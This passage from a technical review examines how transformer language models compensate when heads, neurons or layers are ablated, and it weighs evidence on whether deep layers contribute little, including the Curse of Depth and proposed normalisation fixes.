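Ablating a last-layer head changes r and therefore changes S to a new value, S′. The new logit is the old one plus the change in direct effect, all multiplied by S/S′. The change in the logit is then:

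change = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02 because the vector has become slightly shorter:

change = 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31

The logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, although no other head or neuron has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda suggest that the vector usually shrinks because heads' outputs tend to point in the same direction as the rest of the residual stream.

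This kind of repair affects the model's choice of token less than the increase in the correct token's logit suggests, because normalisation rescales every logit. Suppose that before the ablation the correct token has a logit of 10 and the strongest wrong token has a logit of 8, a lead of 2. After the ablation, the lead would be 9.5 − 8 = 1.5 without rescaling and is 9.69 − 8.16 = 1.53 with it. Rescaling therefore raises the correct token's logit by 0.19 but its lead by only 0.03.

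For one head in Pythia-160M, S/S′ was above 1 on 91% of the tokens examined under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Deleting a layer is a form of zero ablation, so it should often push S/S′ above 1 too. Averaged over many layers and models, normalisation made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as rough because they had to limit each token's value to between 0 and 100% to get a usable average.

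Later experiments suggest that normalisation is a minor cause of compensation in some settings. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) found that it explained at most 4.5% of the response. This may be partly because the paper measured the gap between two sets of logits, which rescaling affects less than it affects a single large logit.

### Neurons that stop pushing back

Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, for a net contribution of 0.3. Ablating the head also removes the neuron's subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The formula gives 0.7 of self-repair, even though no other component has taken over the head's work.

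Rushing and Nanda call these neurons erasure neurons, and found that a few of them often do much of the repair. When they ablated one late head in Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons in each MLP, the neuron that compensated most restored at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The important neurons varied with the text. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors on more than 16% of the tokens they checked.

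Ahmad and colleagues argue that most of what looks like self-repair works this way. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, including Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, whether statements were true or false, and paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the effect on the answer.

The team then gradually changed the signal in those neurons from its normal value, through neutral, to the value for the opposite statement, and measured what 81 later neurons and other directions contributed to the answer. The contributions of 68 of the 81 changed roughly linearly with the signal, whereas the contribution of a backup component that switched on only after a failure should stay flat and then rise. Of these 68, 52 counteracted the main neurons' signal and 16 reinforced it. Lines fitted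 to three settings also predicted the contributions at two settings in between, explaining 65% to 91% of the variation, depending on the model.

In that task, ablation mostly released an opposition already present in the intact model. The evidence is too narrow to support the claim that this explains self-repair in general, because it comes largely from one-word answers to one kind of question. The team also chose the 81 directions because they promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity, so the ratio of 52 to 16 may not hold elsewhere.

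### Backup heads

Researchers first described heads that take over from other heads in GPT-2 small. They tested the model on the kind of sentence about Mary and John that Li and Janson used, where it has to supply the indirect object. Three heads, called name movers, help write the correct name, and eight others are called their backups.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how well the backups work by tracking the margin, which is the logit of the correct name minus that of the other name. Removing all three name movers lowered the margin only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

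To check that the backups caused the recovery, the team removed the name movers but held the backups' outputs at their original values. This lowered the margin by a further 0.57. The test is better evidence than the rise in the backups' contribution alone, because it blocks their response to the removal while keeping their normal contribution.

The response also depended on which heads were missing. When the team removed the name movers, the method for finding backups ranked a true backup above another head about 94% of the time. The team also found 16 other sets of three heads whose removal disturbed the model about as much as removing the name movers did. With those sets removed, the method did no better than chance. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reports something similar in a vision model, where compensation depended on what the ablated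 block had computed and not just on the size of the disturbance.

The name "backup" is slightly misleading, because these heads already helped a little in the intact model, and Rushing and Nanda found cases in ordinary text where they move names themselves. Ahmad and colleagues also tested this circuit, and seven of the ten heads they could test followed their straight-line rule. The contributions of all seven rose as the name movers' signal weakened, so even here the heads may respond gradually rather than switch on.

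Rushing and Nanda suggest why a model might have heads that compensate for a removed one. The residual stream may hold a draft answer, with many components each correcting whatever error remains. Once one head supplies a missing name, later heads have nothing to add. If that head is removed, the error is still there for later heads to correct. This theory predicts self-repair even in a model that was never trained to handle broken parts, but they call it speculative. They also mention that the model doesn't seem to compensate for the loss of induction heads, which continue repeated patterns.

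Backups may be uncommon outside this circuit. When Gong and colleagues tried to predict which heads would compensate across four mechanisms, their predictions were in the right direction in 11 of 12 cases, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) describes removing the components that four models use to tell living things from objects, then searching for others that could replace them. The search found almost none, although it could have missed a backup spread over many components.

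### Whole layers

Engineers delete whole layers, which are much larger than heads or neurons. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues studied whole layers in seven model families in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026). In five of the families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer tended to undo part of what the previous layer had added. The cosine similarity between the two additions was typically between −0.3 and −0.15. At a similarity of −0.2, the second of two equally long additions cancels a fifth of the first. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show this pattern.

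A layer can partly cancel the previous layer's output in ordinary use, without any ablation. This correction grew and shrank with the earlier layer's output, becoming stronger when the team doubled that output. When they removed it completely, the next layer's addition often pointed in the same direction as the missing output, most strongly in the early layers. After a layer is deleted, its neighbour may therefore both stop cancelling it and partly replace it. The team warns that complete removal puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, and that a different mechanism may cause the reversal.

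This only partly explains the deletion results. The correction is strongest in the first two thirds of a model, but Gromov and colleagues and Men and colleagues mostly removed deeper layers. Patrawala and colleagues measured directions in the residual stream, not predictions, so their results don't show how much of a lost answer the next layer restores.

*Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) skips whole layers in models that work on tables of data instead of text, and measures the resulting predictions. Predictions read out immediately after a skip were often much worse, but the final predictions were sometimes almost unchanged. When early layers were removed from TabPFN, one family of these models, performance typically did not recover.

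### Removing two layers at once

If one layer compensates for the loss of another, removing both should reveal it. For example, layer 1 might raise the logit for "Paris" from 0 to 3, and layer 2 might add whatever is needed to bring that logit up to 3. If the strongest wrong answer has a logit of 1, the model still answers "Paris" when either layer is removed, but gets the answer wrong when both are.

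| Layers kept | Layer 1 adds | Layer 2 adds | Logit for "Paris" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 3 | 0 | 3 | Right |
| Layer 2 only | | 3 | 3 | Right |
| Layer 1 only | 3 | | 3 | Right |
| Neither | | | 0 | Wrong |

Removing either layer alone does no harm, but removing both does. Layer 1 has a direct effect of 3 and a total effect of 0, so its self-repair is 3. Layer 2's direct and total effects are both 0, the same as for a layer that does nothing. Gong and colleagues prove that measuring each component only in the intact model can't always distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component. To tell them apart, the experimenter has to remove the first component and then test the second again.

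Joint removal compares the damage from removing both layers with the sum of the damage from removing each one alone. Here, the joint damage is 3 and the sum is 0. We would expect the joint damage to be much larger than the sum if the layers can substitute for each other, but other things can also cause this.

Measuring only accuracy can make layers appear to compensate for each other when they don't. Suppose the correct answer's logit leads its closest competitor's by 1.5, and two layers each contribute 1 to that lead. Removing either layer reduces the lead to 0.5, so the answer is still right. Removing both reduces it to −0.5, so the answer is wrong. The joint loss of 2 is the sum of the two separate losses, so neither layer was making up for the other's removal. Joint removal is therefore more informative when experimenters measure logits instead of accuracy.

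Su and colleagues provide the most thorough test on whole layers. They removed pairs of layers from Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, excluding the few pairs whose removal alone more than doubled perplexity. Removing two nearby pairs together raised the loss by more than the sum of their separate effects. This excess shrank as the distance between the pairs grew, and was close to zero beyond about 10 layers.

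When 12 of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers were removed without repair, cutting the best continuous block left perplexity 190% higher than cutting the best scattered set. This contradicts Gromov and colleagues' expectation that one continuous cut would be safer than several. When Su and colleagues patched each gap with a fitted matrix, the best choice became a single block, or a block plus one short run. Gromov's expectation may therefore hold better for healed models than for unhealed ones.

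Su and colleagues tested whether self-repair explains the excess damage from removing two layers together, and concluded that it does not. They measured how much of the removed contribution later layers restored, and this barely predicted which pairs would cause excess damage (a rank correlation of 0.17, compared with 0.72 for the distance between the two layers). They found some support for another explanation, that nearby layers do similar things. Similarity predicted the excess in Llama and the smaller Qwen model, weakly in the larger Qwen model and not at all in Gemma. Some layers may therefore do some of the same work in the intact model, without either one compensating for the loss of the other.

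Removing several layers together can also do less damage than the sum of the damage from removing each one alone. *Accordion* (2026) describes a model that runs some of its layers twice. Removing the second-pass contributions of layers 7, 8 and 9 one at a time raised the loss by a total of 0.0247 nats per token, while removing all three together raised it by only 0.0081. This could happen if the layers form a chain in which each needs the one before it. Removing any one of them would then break the chain, and adding up the three results would count the same break three times. The paper says that the mechanism can't be identified from these numbers.

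Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, studied small models trained to reverse or sort sequences. Removing a group of early components together did 14 times as much damage as predicted from removing each one alone. Testing layers one at a time can therefore make a group of them look far less important than it is.

Deleting a large block of layers is a joint-removal test. Gromov and colleagues cut dozens of neighbouring layers from Llama-2-70B, and its MMLU score stayed roughly flat. If each of those layers had been removable only because the others in the block could compensate for its loss, removing them together should have lowered the score. Any layers that compensated for the cut on MMLU must have been among those that remained. Results from large cuts are therefore stronger evidence of redundancy on MMLU than any number of single-layer removals.

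### Is compensation just another word for redundancy?

For someone who wants a smaller model, it doesn't matter why a layer can be removed. If the other layers make up for its loss, the model doesn't need it. The total effect of removing the layer is the right quantity to measure, because the smaller model will include any compensation.

But the layer may still have contributed to the intact model's output. In the "Paris" example, layer 1 supplied the answer every time the intact model ran. Whether layer 1 is redundant also depends on which other layers have been removed, because it becomes essential once layer 2 is gone.

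Compensation is also usually incomplete. An average recovery of 70% leaves a real loss, which a multiple-choice test may miss. When the recovery comes from erasure neurons, the model has lost the component's net contribution, which was small to begin with, and no spare layer has replaced it.

Rushing and Nanda ask whether a head with a large direct effect is irrelevant, or important but compensated for, if later components perfectly repair its loss. That depends partly on what "important" means. The head produces the answer in the intact model, but an ablation score measures only how well the model can produce the answer without it.

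### When ablation makes a layer look too important

Ablation can also exaggerate a layer's importance, because it gives later layers unfamiliar inputs. Kim and colleagues cite these changed inputs to explain why the effect of removing several layers together differs from the sum of their individual effects. McGrath and colleagues found that ablating early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect. Such a total effect could come from the loss of information those layers provided or from later layers processing unfamiliar inputs badly, and its size alone doesn't show which.

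Ahmad and colleagues show that setting an output to zero can do more than remove its signal. Suppose a neuron has a value of 3 for true statements and 1 for false ones. The neutral value is halfway between them, at 2. Setting the neuron to 0 sends a stronger "false" signal than any real false statement would, even when the statement is true. Zero would be neutral for a neuron with values of 1 and −1. The same ablation method can therefore range from mild to extreme depending on the prompt.

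Su and colleagues checked whether unfamiliar inputs caused the extra damage from removing nearby layers. They replaced each missing layer with its average addition to the residual stream, which corrects the overall shift in the stream, but the extra damage remained. The extra damage therefore seems to come from losing what the layers computed. The check isn't complete, because an average can't correct a mismatch that varies from token to token.

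Experiments with fitted matrices suggest that some of the damage from deleting layers is easy to undo. Deleting the 12 layers whose removal did the least harm raised Llama-3.1-8B's perplexity from 13.7 to 84.2. Filling the gaps left by those same layers with fitted matrices lowered it to 44.1, which removes about a third of the increase in loss. Some of that improvement probably came from correcting a mismatch between the remaining layers, but a matrix can also approximate the simpler part of what a layer computes, so the experiment doesn't show how much was due to mismatch.

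## What other evidence suggests that deep layers do little?

Deleting a layer can make it look more or less important than it is, so deletion alone is weak evidence that deep layers do little. Researchers have also tracked what each layer adds to the residual stream, measured how strongly later layers depend on it, and trained models in ways meant to make better use of their depth. The results are good evidence that ordinary training leaves deep layers underused, but much weaker evidence that those layers contribute nothing.

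### Skipping a layer and watching the rest

The most detailed measurements come from *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, by Róbert Csordás, Christopher Manning and Christopher Potts of Stanford University. They worked mainly on Llama-3.1-70B, which has 80 layers, and took most of their results from ten GSM8K problems.

One study compared the length of what each layer adds to the residual stream with the length of the stream itself. The ratio held fairly steady through the first half of the model, dropped sharply near the middle and rose again only in the last few layers. Because a small addition can still have large effects, the study also tested how much later layers rely on each layer.

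To do this, they ran a prompt and recorded each layer's addition, Δ(l). Then they ran it again with an earlier layer s skipped, and recorded the new additions, Δ′(l):

effect of s on l = ‖Δ(l) − Δ′(l)‖ / ‖Δ(l)‖

An effect of 0 means layer l added the same thing as before, and 0.2 means its addition changed by a fifth of its length. The team kept the largest effect over all tokens and prompts, so even an occasional dependence would show.

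Skipping a layer in the first half greatly changed what later layers added, while skipping one in the second half changed it little. The measured changes are maximums, so the low values are strong evidence that late layers depend only weakly on each other. They also fit Patrawala and colleagues' finding that layers correct their neighbours mostly in the first two thirds of a model.

But when Csordás and colleagues skipped a late layer, the prediction of the current token changed about as much as when they skipped an early one. They conclude that late layers perform "important, but independent, computations". Their abstract is easy to misread on this point because it states that skipping late layers has a much smaller effect on "future computations and output predictions", which holds for predictions at later positions but not for the current token.

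A layer can work independently of its neighbours and still matter. Suppose each of the 40 layers in the second half adds 0.1 to the correct token's logit lead over its closest competitor, without using what the others added. Skipping one layer leaves the other 39 additions unchanged and lowers the lead by 0.1, which hardly matters. Skipping all 40 lowers it by 4, which makes the correct token about 55 times less probable relative to the competitor.

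Taking maximums makes the result for the current token less informative, because one strongly affected token is enough to make a layer look important. The measurements are therefore evidence against the claim that late layers contribute nothing, but they don't show how often each layer matters.

### Work on the current token

The team also skipped layers only for tokens up to a certain point in the text and looked for changes at later positions. Skipping layers in the second half of the model had almost no effect on those later positions, apart from a few layers at the very top.

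Some of this drop follows from how transformers work. What a layer adds at one position can reach later positions only through attention in the layers above it, so what the last layer adds can't reach them. But the 45th of 80 layers still has 35 above it, which means this constraint can't explain a drop that begins near the middle.

The finding may explain why ShortGPT-gen, which skips the low-scoring layers only for prompt tokens, recovered most of the lost GSM8K accuracy. If late layers matter mainly for the token that the model is about to predict, skipping them for prompt tokens should do little harm.

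Csordás and colleagues then read predictions from earlier layers with the logit lens, which works like the tuned lens but without the fitted map. From around the middle of the model, these predictions moved steadily towards the final ones. They infer that the second half of the model mostly refines next-token probabilities. *From Words to Amino Acids* describes a similar pattern in protein language models, including some that don't predict sequences from left to right.

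The team considers it wasteful to use half the layers for this refinement, because most tasks depend only on the few most probable tokens. But pretraining rewards accurate probabilities for whatever token comes next, and work by Gupta and colleagues suggests that refinement may be how a rarer word becomes more probable than a common one. The evidence here suggests that these layers make small, late adjustments. It doesn't show whether different training could make them do something more useful.

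### Do harder problems use more layers?

A model that solves a problem in steps within a single pass has to finish one step before a later layer can use the result. Harder problems should therefore draw on deeper layers. Csordás and colleagues tested this with a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's importance e(l):

d = Σ l · e(l) / Σ e(l)

If layers 10, 20 and 30 have importances of 3, 2 and 1, the score is 16.7. If a harder problem reverses the importances, the score rises to 23.3.

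The score stayed flat across the difficulty levels of MATH, a set of competition problems, and across MQuAKE questions that require different numbers of factual steps. The team used 20 examples at each level. They also replaced the residual stream at single tokens with an uninformative average to see how deep into the model each token still mattered. In one arithmetic example, the tokens for every step stopped mattering at about the same depth, near the middle, with no sign that later steps ran in later layers.

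The depth score counts only a layer's influence on later positions. If a hard problem made late layers do more for the current token, the score would not reflect it.

In December 2025, Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, applied similar methods to Qwen-2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They defined "effective depth" as the layer where a model appears to switch from building features to refining them, and located it in three ways:

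- **Cosine similarity:** the layers' additions stop pointing against the residual stream, on average, and start pointing along with it.
- **KL divergence:** the gap between the logit lens prediction and the final prediction falls below half its maximum.
- **Token overlap:** the overlap between the top five tokens in those two predictions first exceeds 30%.

Here is how far through the layers the switch came on GSM8K, for the versions trained to follow instructions:

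| Parameters | Layers | Cosine similarity | KL divergence | Token overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 28 | 75% | 82% | 86% |
| 7 billion | 28 | 75% | 93% | 96% |
| 14 billion | 48 | 69% | 88% | 96% |
| 32 billion | 64 | 73% | 92% | 95% |

The share of layers after the switch stayed roughly constant as models grew, so bigger models had more of them. The number depends heavily on the measure. In the 14-billion-parameter model, 15 of the 48 layers come after the switch by cosine similarity, but only 2 by token overlap.

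Training for long written reasoning didn't consistently move the switch deeper. Hu and colleagues compared four base models with versions trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. Measured by cosine similarity on GSM8K, the trained version switched at the same layer as its base model in two pairs, earlier in one and later in one. The team concludes that the trained versions reason better because they write more, rather than because they compute more deeply for each token.

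Task difficulty made little difference either. In all three 14-billion-parameter models, the cosine switch came three to five layers later on GSM8K than on HellaSwag, but no later on the much harder AIME24.

Hu and colleagues acknowledge "some instability" in their measures, particularly the two based on the logit lens. In the smallest reasoning model, the KL measure put the switch at layer 1 on GSM8K, layer 20 on HellaSwag and layer 24 on AIME24. The name "effective depth" also overstates the finding. When the KL divergence has just fallen below half its maximum, the remaining layers still have to remove nearly half of that maximum, so calling them ineffective would be wrong. The study is better evidence for a stable division of labour between earlier and later layers than for idle layers.

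Both studies averaged over many tokens in long answers, which could hide a difference between easy and hard steps. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* by asking for a single word. They wrote stories that link two people through a chain of 2 to 10 family relations, each ending with an unfinished sentence such as "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's", and used the logit lens to see at which layer the right word appeared.

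In several of the larger models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy began to rise several layers earlier on short chains than on long ones. Most smaller models showed little difference. Curth and colleagues call the evidence from pretrained models limited, but it is enough to reject the claim that models never use more depth for harder problems.

The effect was clearer when the team retrained all the weights of GPT-2 and Pythia models on these stories, although the models then lost their general language ability. Csordás and colleagues likewise found that small models trained from scratch on mathematics used more depth for later steps. A transformer can therefore learn to use its depth this way, but general pretraining may do too little to encourage it.

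### Do deeper models do anything new?

If extra layers made new kinds of computation possible, a deep model's late layers should have no counterpart in a shallower model. Csordás and colleagues tested this with two Qwen-2.5 models, one with 28 layers and one with 48. For every pair of layers, one from each model, they fitted a linear map that predicts the deeper model's residual stream from the shallower model's.

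Layers matched best at the same relative depth, so a layer halfway through one model corresponded to a layer halfway through the other. The team concludes that the deeper model spreads the same kind of computation over more layers, in smaller steps. This would also explain why a deep model can lose a layer with so little effect on its performance.

The conclusion is plausible but goes somewhat beyond the evidence. The pattern shows which layers match best, not how well they match, so anything new in the deeper model could lie in what the maps failed to predict. The result also comes from only one pair of models.

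Layers that each make small changes can still improve a model together. Across 132 base models on a public leaderboard, Csordás and colleagues found that deeper models scored higher even after they accounted for width. Deeper models may also be newer or trained on more data, which could explain their higher scores. Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026) largely ruled out these explanations in *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* by training models that differed only in their number of layers.

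They then replaced each layer with the linear map that best imitated it. If this raised the loss by more than 10%, they counted the layer as effective:

| Layers | Effective | Low-effectiveness | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 0 | 13.72 |
| 16 | 13 | 3 | 13.65 |
| 24 | 15 | 9 | 13.53 |
| 32 | 18 | 14 | 13.47 |

(The text of the paper gives a usefulness score of 0.75 for the 12-layer model, which would mean 9 effective layers instead of 12.)

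Going from 12 to 32 layers brought clearly diminishing returns, with only 6 more effective layers and a perplexity improvement of less than 2%. But a layer labeled "low-effectiveness" could still matter a good deal, because the label applies even if replacing the layer with a linear map raises loss by almost 10%. At a perplexity of 13.47, a 10% rise in loss multiplies perplexity by about 1.3. The test also doesn't count useful work that a linear map can do. It shows that many layers in deeper models do work simple enough for a linear map to mostly reproduce.

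### Layers labelled as inactive

Shemiranifar (2025), in *Void in Language Models*, makes a stronger claim, that models leave some layers "unactivated". The method looks at how much each layer lengthens the residual stream for each token:

progress(l) = ‖x(l+1)‖ − ‖x(l)‖

A layer counts as a void for a token if its progress, meaning the change it makes to the stream's length, is less than 0.8 times the difference between the largest and smallest progress so far. This rule can count a layer as a void even when it is active in the ordinary sense. If the largest and smallest progress were 10 and 0, a layer that lengthened the stream by 7 would be a void. So would a layer that changed the vector (3, 4) into (5, 0), because both vectors have length 5.

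The best-known result comes from skipping the voids in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model's MMLU score rose from 69.2% to 71.3% while it used about 30% of its layers per token. That gain is too large to be sampling error, and the result is an example of how little of a model some multiple-choice questions require.

The other results are weaker. Across three models and three tests, skipping voids raised the score in three cases and lowered it in six, including for all three models on BoolQ. Mistral-7B rose from 13.9% to 18.4% on GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option graduate-level science questions, but this was still below the 25% expected from guessing. In one example, the Qwen model solved an algebra problem correctly with its voids skipped, then repeated the word "three" hundreds of times.

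Shemiranifar's evidence also doesn't fit well with the claim that deep layers do little. In the Qwen model, the layers most often skipped were in the middle, around layers 10 to 13 of 28. The layers that counted as voids varied from token to token, and between reading the prompt and writing the answer. The results suggest that models can do without many layers for some tokens on some tests, but they don't show that any particular layer contributes nothing.

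### The Curse of Depth

Why would deep layers make smaller changes in the first place? Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, blame the position of the normalisation step. In most current models, the attention and MLP parts each normalise their input before working on it, a design called Pre-LN:

x_new = x + f(norm(x))

Normalisation divides the vector by σ, the standard deviation of its numbers. If σ is 10, a change of 1 in the residual stream becomes a change of only 0.1 in what f receives. The derivative of the whole step is therefore roughly:

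I + (derivative of f) / σ

Here I is the identity matrix, the derivative of a function that returns its input unchanged. Each addition tends to increase σ, so the second term shrinks with depth and deep layers come closer to the identity.

How much this matters depends on how fast σ grows. If σ doubled at every layer, the values of 1/σ would be 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, and their sum would stay below 2 however many layers the model had. If the variance, σ², grew by 1 at each layer instead, 1/σ would shrink much more slowly, and the first 100 values would add up to about 18.6.

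Sun and colleagues prove that the variance grows at least linearly and at most exponentially. Their conclusion that very deep layers become nearly useless depends on the growth being near the exponential end of that range. The proof assumes that activations and weights are independent and normally distributed, which may not be true in a trained model.

In their measurements on Llama-2-7B, the derivatives look increasingly like the identity matrix in deeper layers, which agrees with the general prediction. But these layers may still contribute something. A layer that added the same large vector to every input would have exactly the identity as its derivative, and later layers might need that vector. The team also averaged the derivatives over tokens, which could cancel out effects that differ between tokens.

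One experiment trained two models of 130 million parameters that differed only in where normalisation was applied. With Pre-LN, the deep layers were similar to one another, and removing them had little effect. With normalisation after each addition (Post-LN), the early layers were expendable instead. The position of normalisation therefore seems to influence where the weak layers are, but moving it did not eliminate them.

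"The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models" defines the curse as deep layers contributing "significantly less (but not nothing)". Even this account, the most critical of deep layers, describes them as making small contributions and having capacity that better training might use.

### Training deep layers to do more

Sun and colleagues propose a fix called LayerNorm Scaling, which multiplies the normalised input of layer l by 1/√l. The input to layer 4 is therefore halved, and the input to layer 16 is divided by four. This slows the growth of the residual stream. In the 130-million-parameter model, the variance after the last layer reached about 25 instead of 175.

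It also improved predictions at every size they tried:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Perplexity, Pre-LN | Perplexity, with scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 million | 2.2 billion | 26.73 | 25.76 |
| 250 million | 3.9 billion | 21.92 | 20.35 |
| 350 million | 6.0 billion | 19.58 | 18.20 |
| 1 billion | 8.9 billion | 17.02 | 15.71 |

In a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens, the scaling lowered the loss from 2.69 to 2.50, which reduces perplexity by about 17%. In a 130-million-parameter model, removing deep layers hurt performance more with the scaling than without it, which suggests that those layers contributed more to the model's predictions when the scaling was used.

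These training runs were short, though, and the benefit may not last. In *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 400 billion tokens, and the loss was 1.97 with LayerNorm Scaling and 1.96 without it. By their measures, the scaled model used its late layers less than the ordinary one. *LayerRoPE* (2026) reports that models with LayerNorm Scaling start to do worse beyond 96 layers, even with a learning rate tuned for the method. In the paper's main comparison, Pre-LN models kept improving up to 256 layers.

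In *Post-LayerNorm Is Back*, Chen and Wei (2026) combined Post-LN with a different kind of connection between layers, and their models beat Pre-LN models at every depth from 64 to 1,024 layers. This supports the view that normalisation limits what very deep models can do, although the new connections may explain some of the improvement.

The best evidence of unused capacity comes from another experiment by Kapl and colleagues, because it compared two models with the same final architecture. They started with a four-layer model and repeatedly inserted four more layers in the middle, copied from the existing ones, until it had 24. They also trained an ordinary 24-layer model on the same data.

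When the tuned lens was used to read an answer after every layer on a task of tracking the values of variables, the ordinary model reached its final accuracy by layer 18, while the grown models kept improving up to the last layer. Skipping late layers also harmed the grown models more than the ordinary one. The better of two ways of growing the model raised accuracy on mathematical word problems from 13.8% to 18.6%.

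Some of the gain may have come from copying layers, which may encourage the model to repeat useful computations, rather than from using late layers more. Even so, the experiment shows that a 24-layer model of this design can reason better than it does after ordinary training. The model with copied layers had the same average next-token loss as the ordinary model, 1.96, so the ordinary model's late layers may have helped with next-token prediction while leaving some capacity for reasoning unused.
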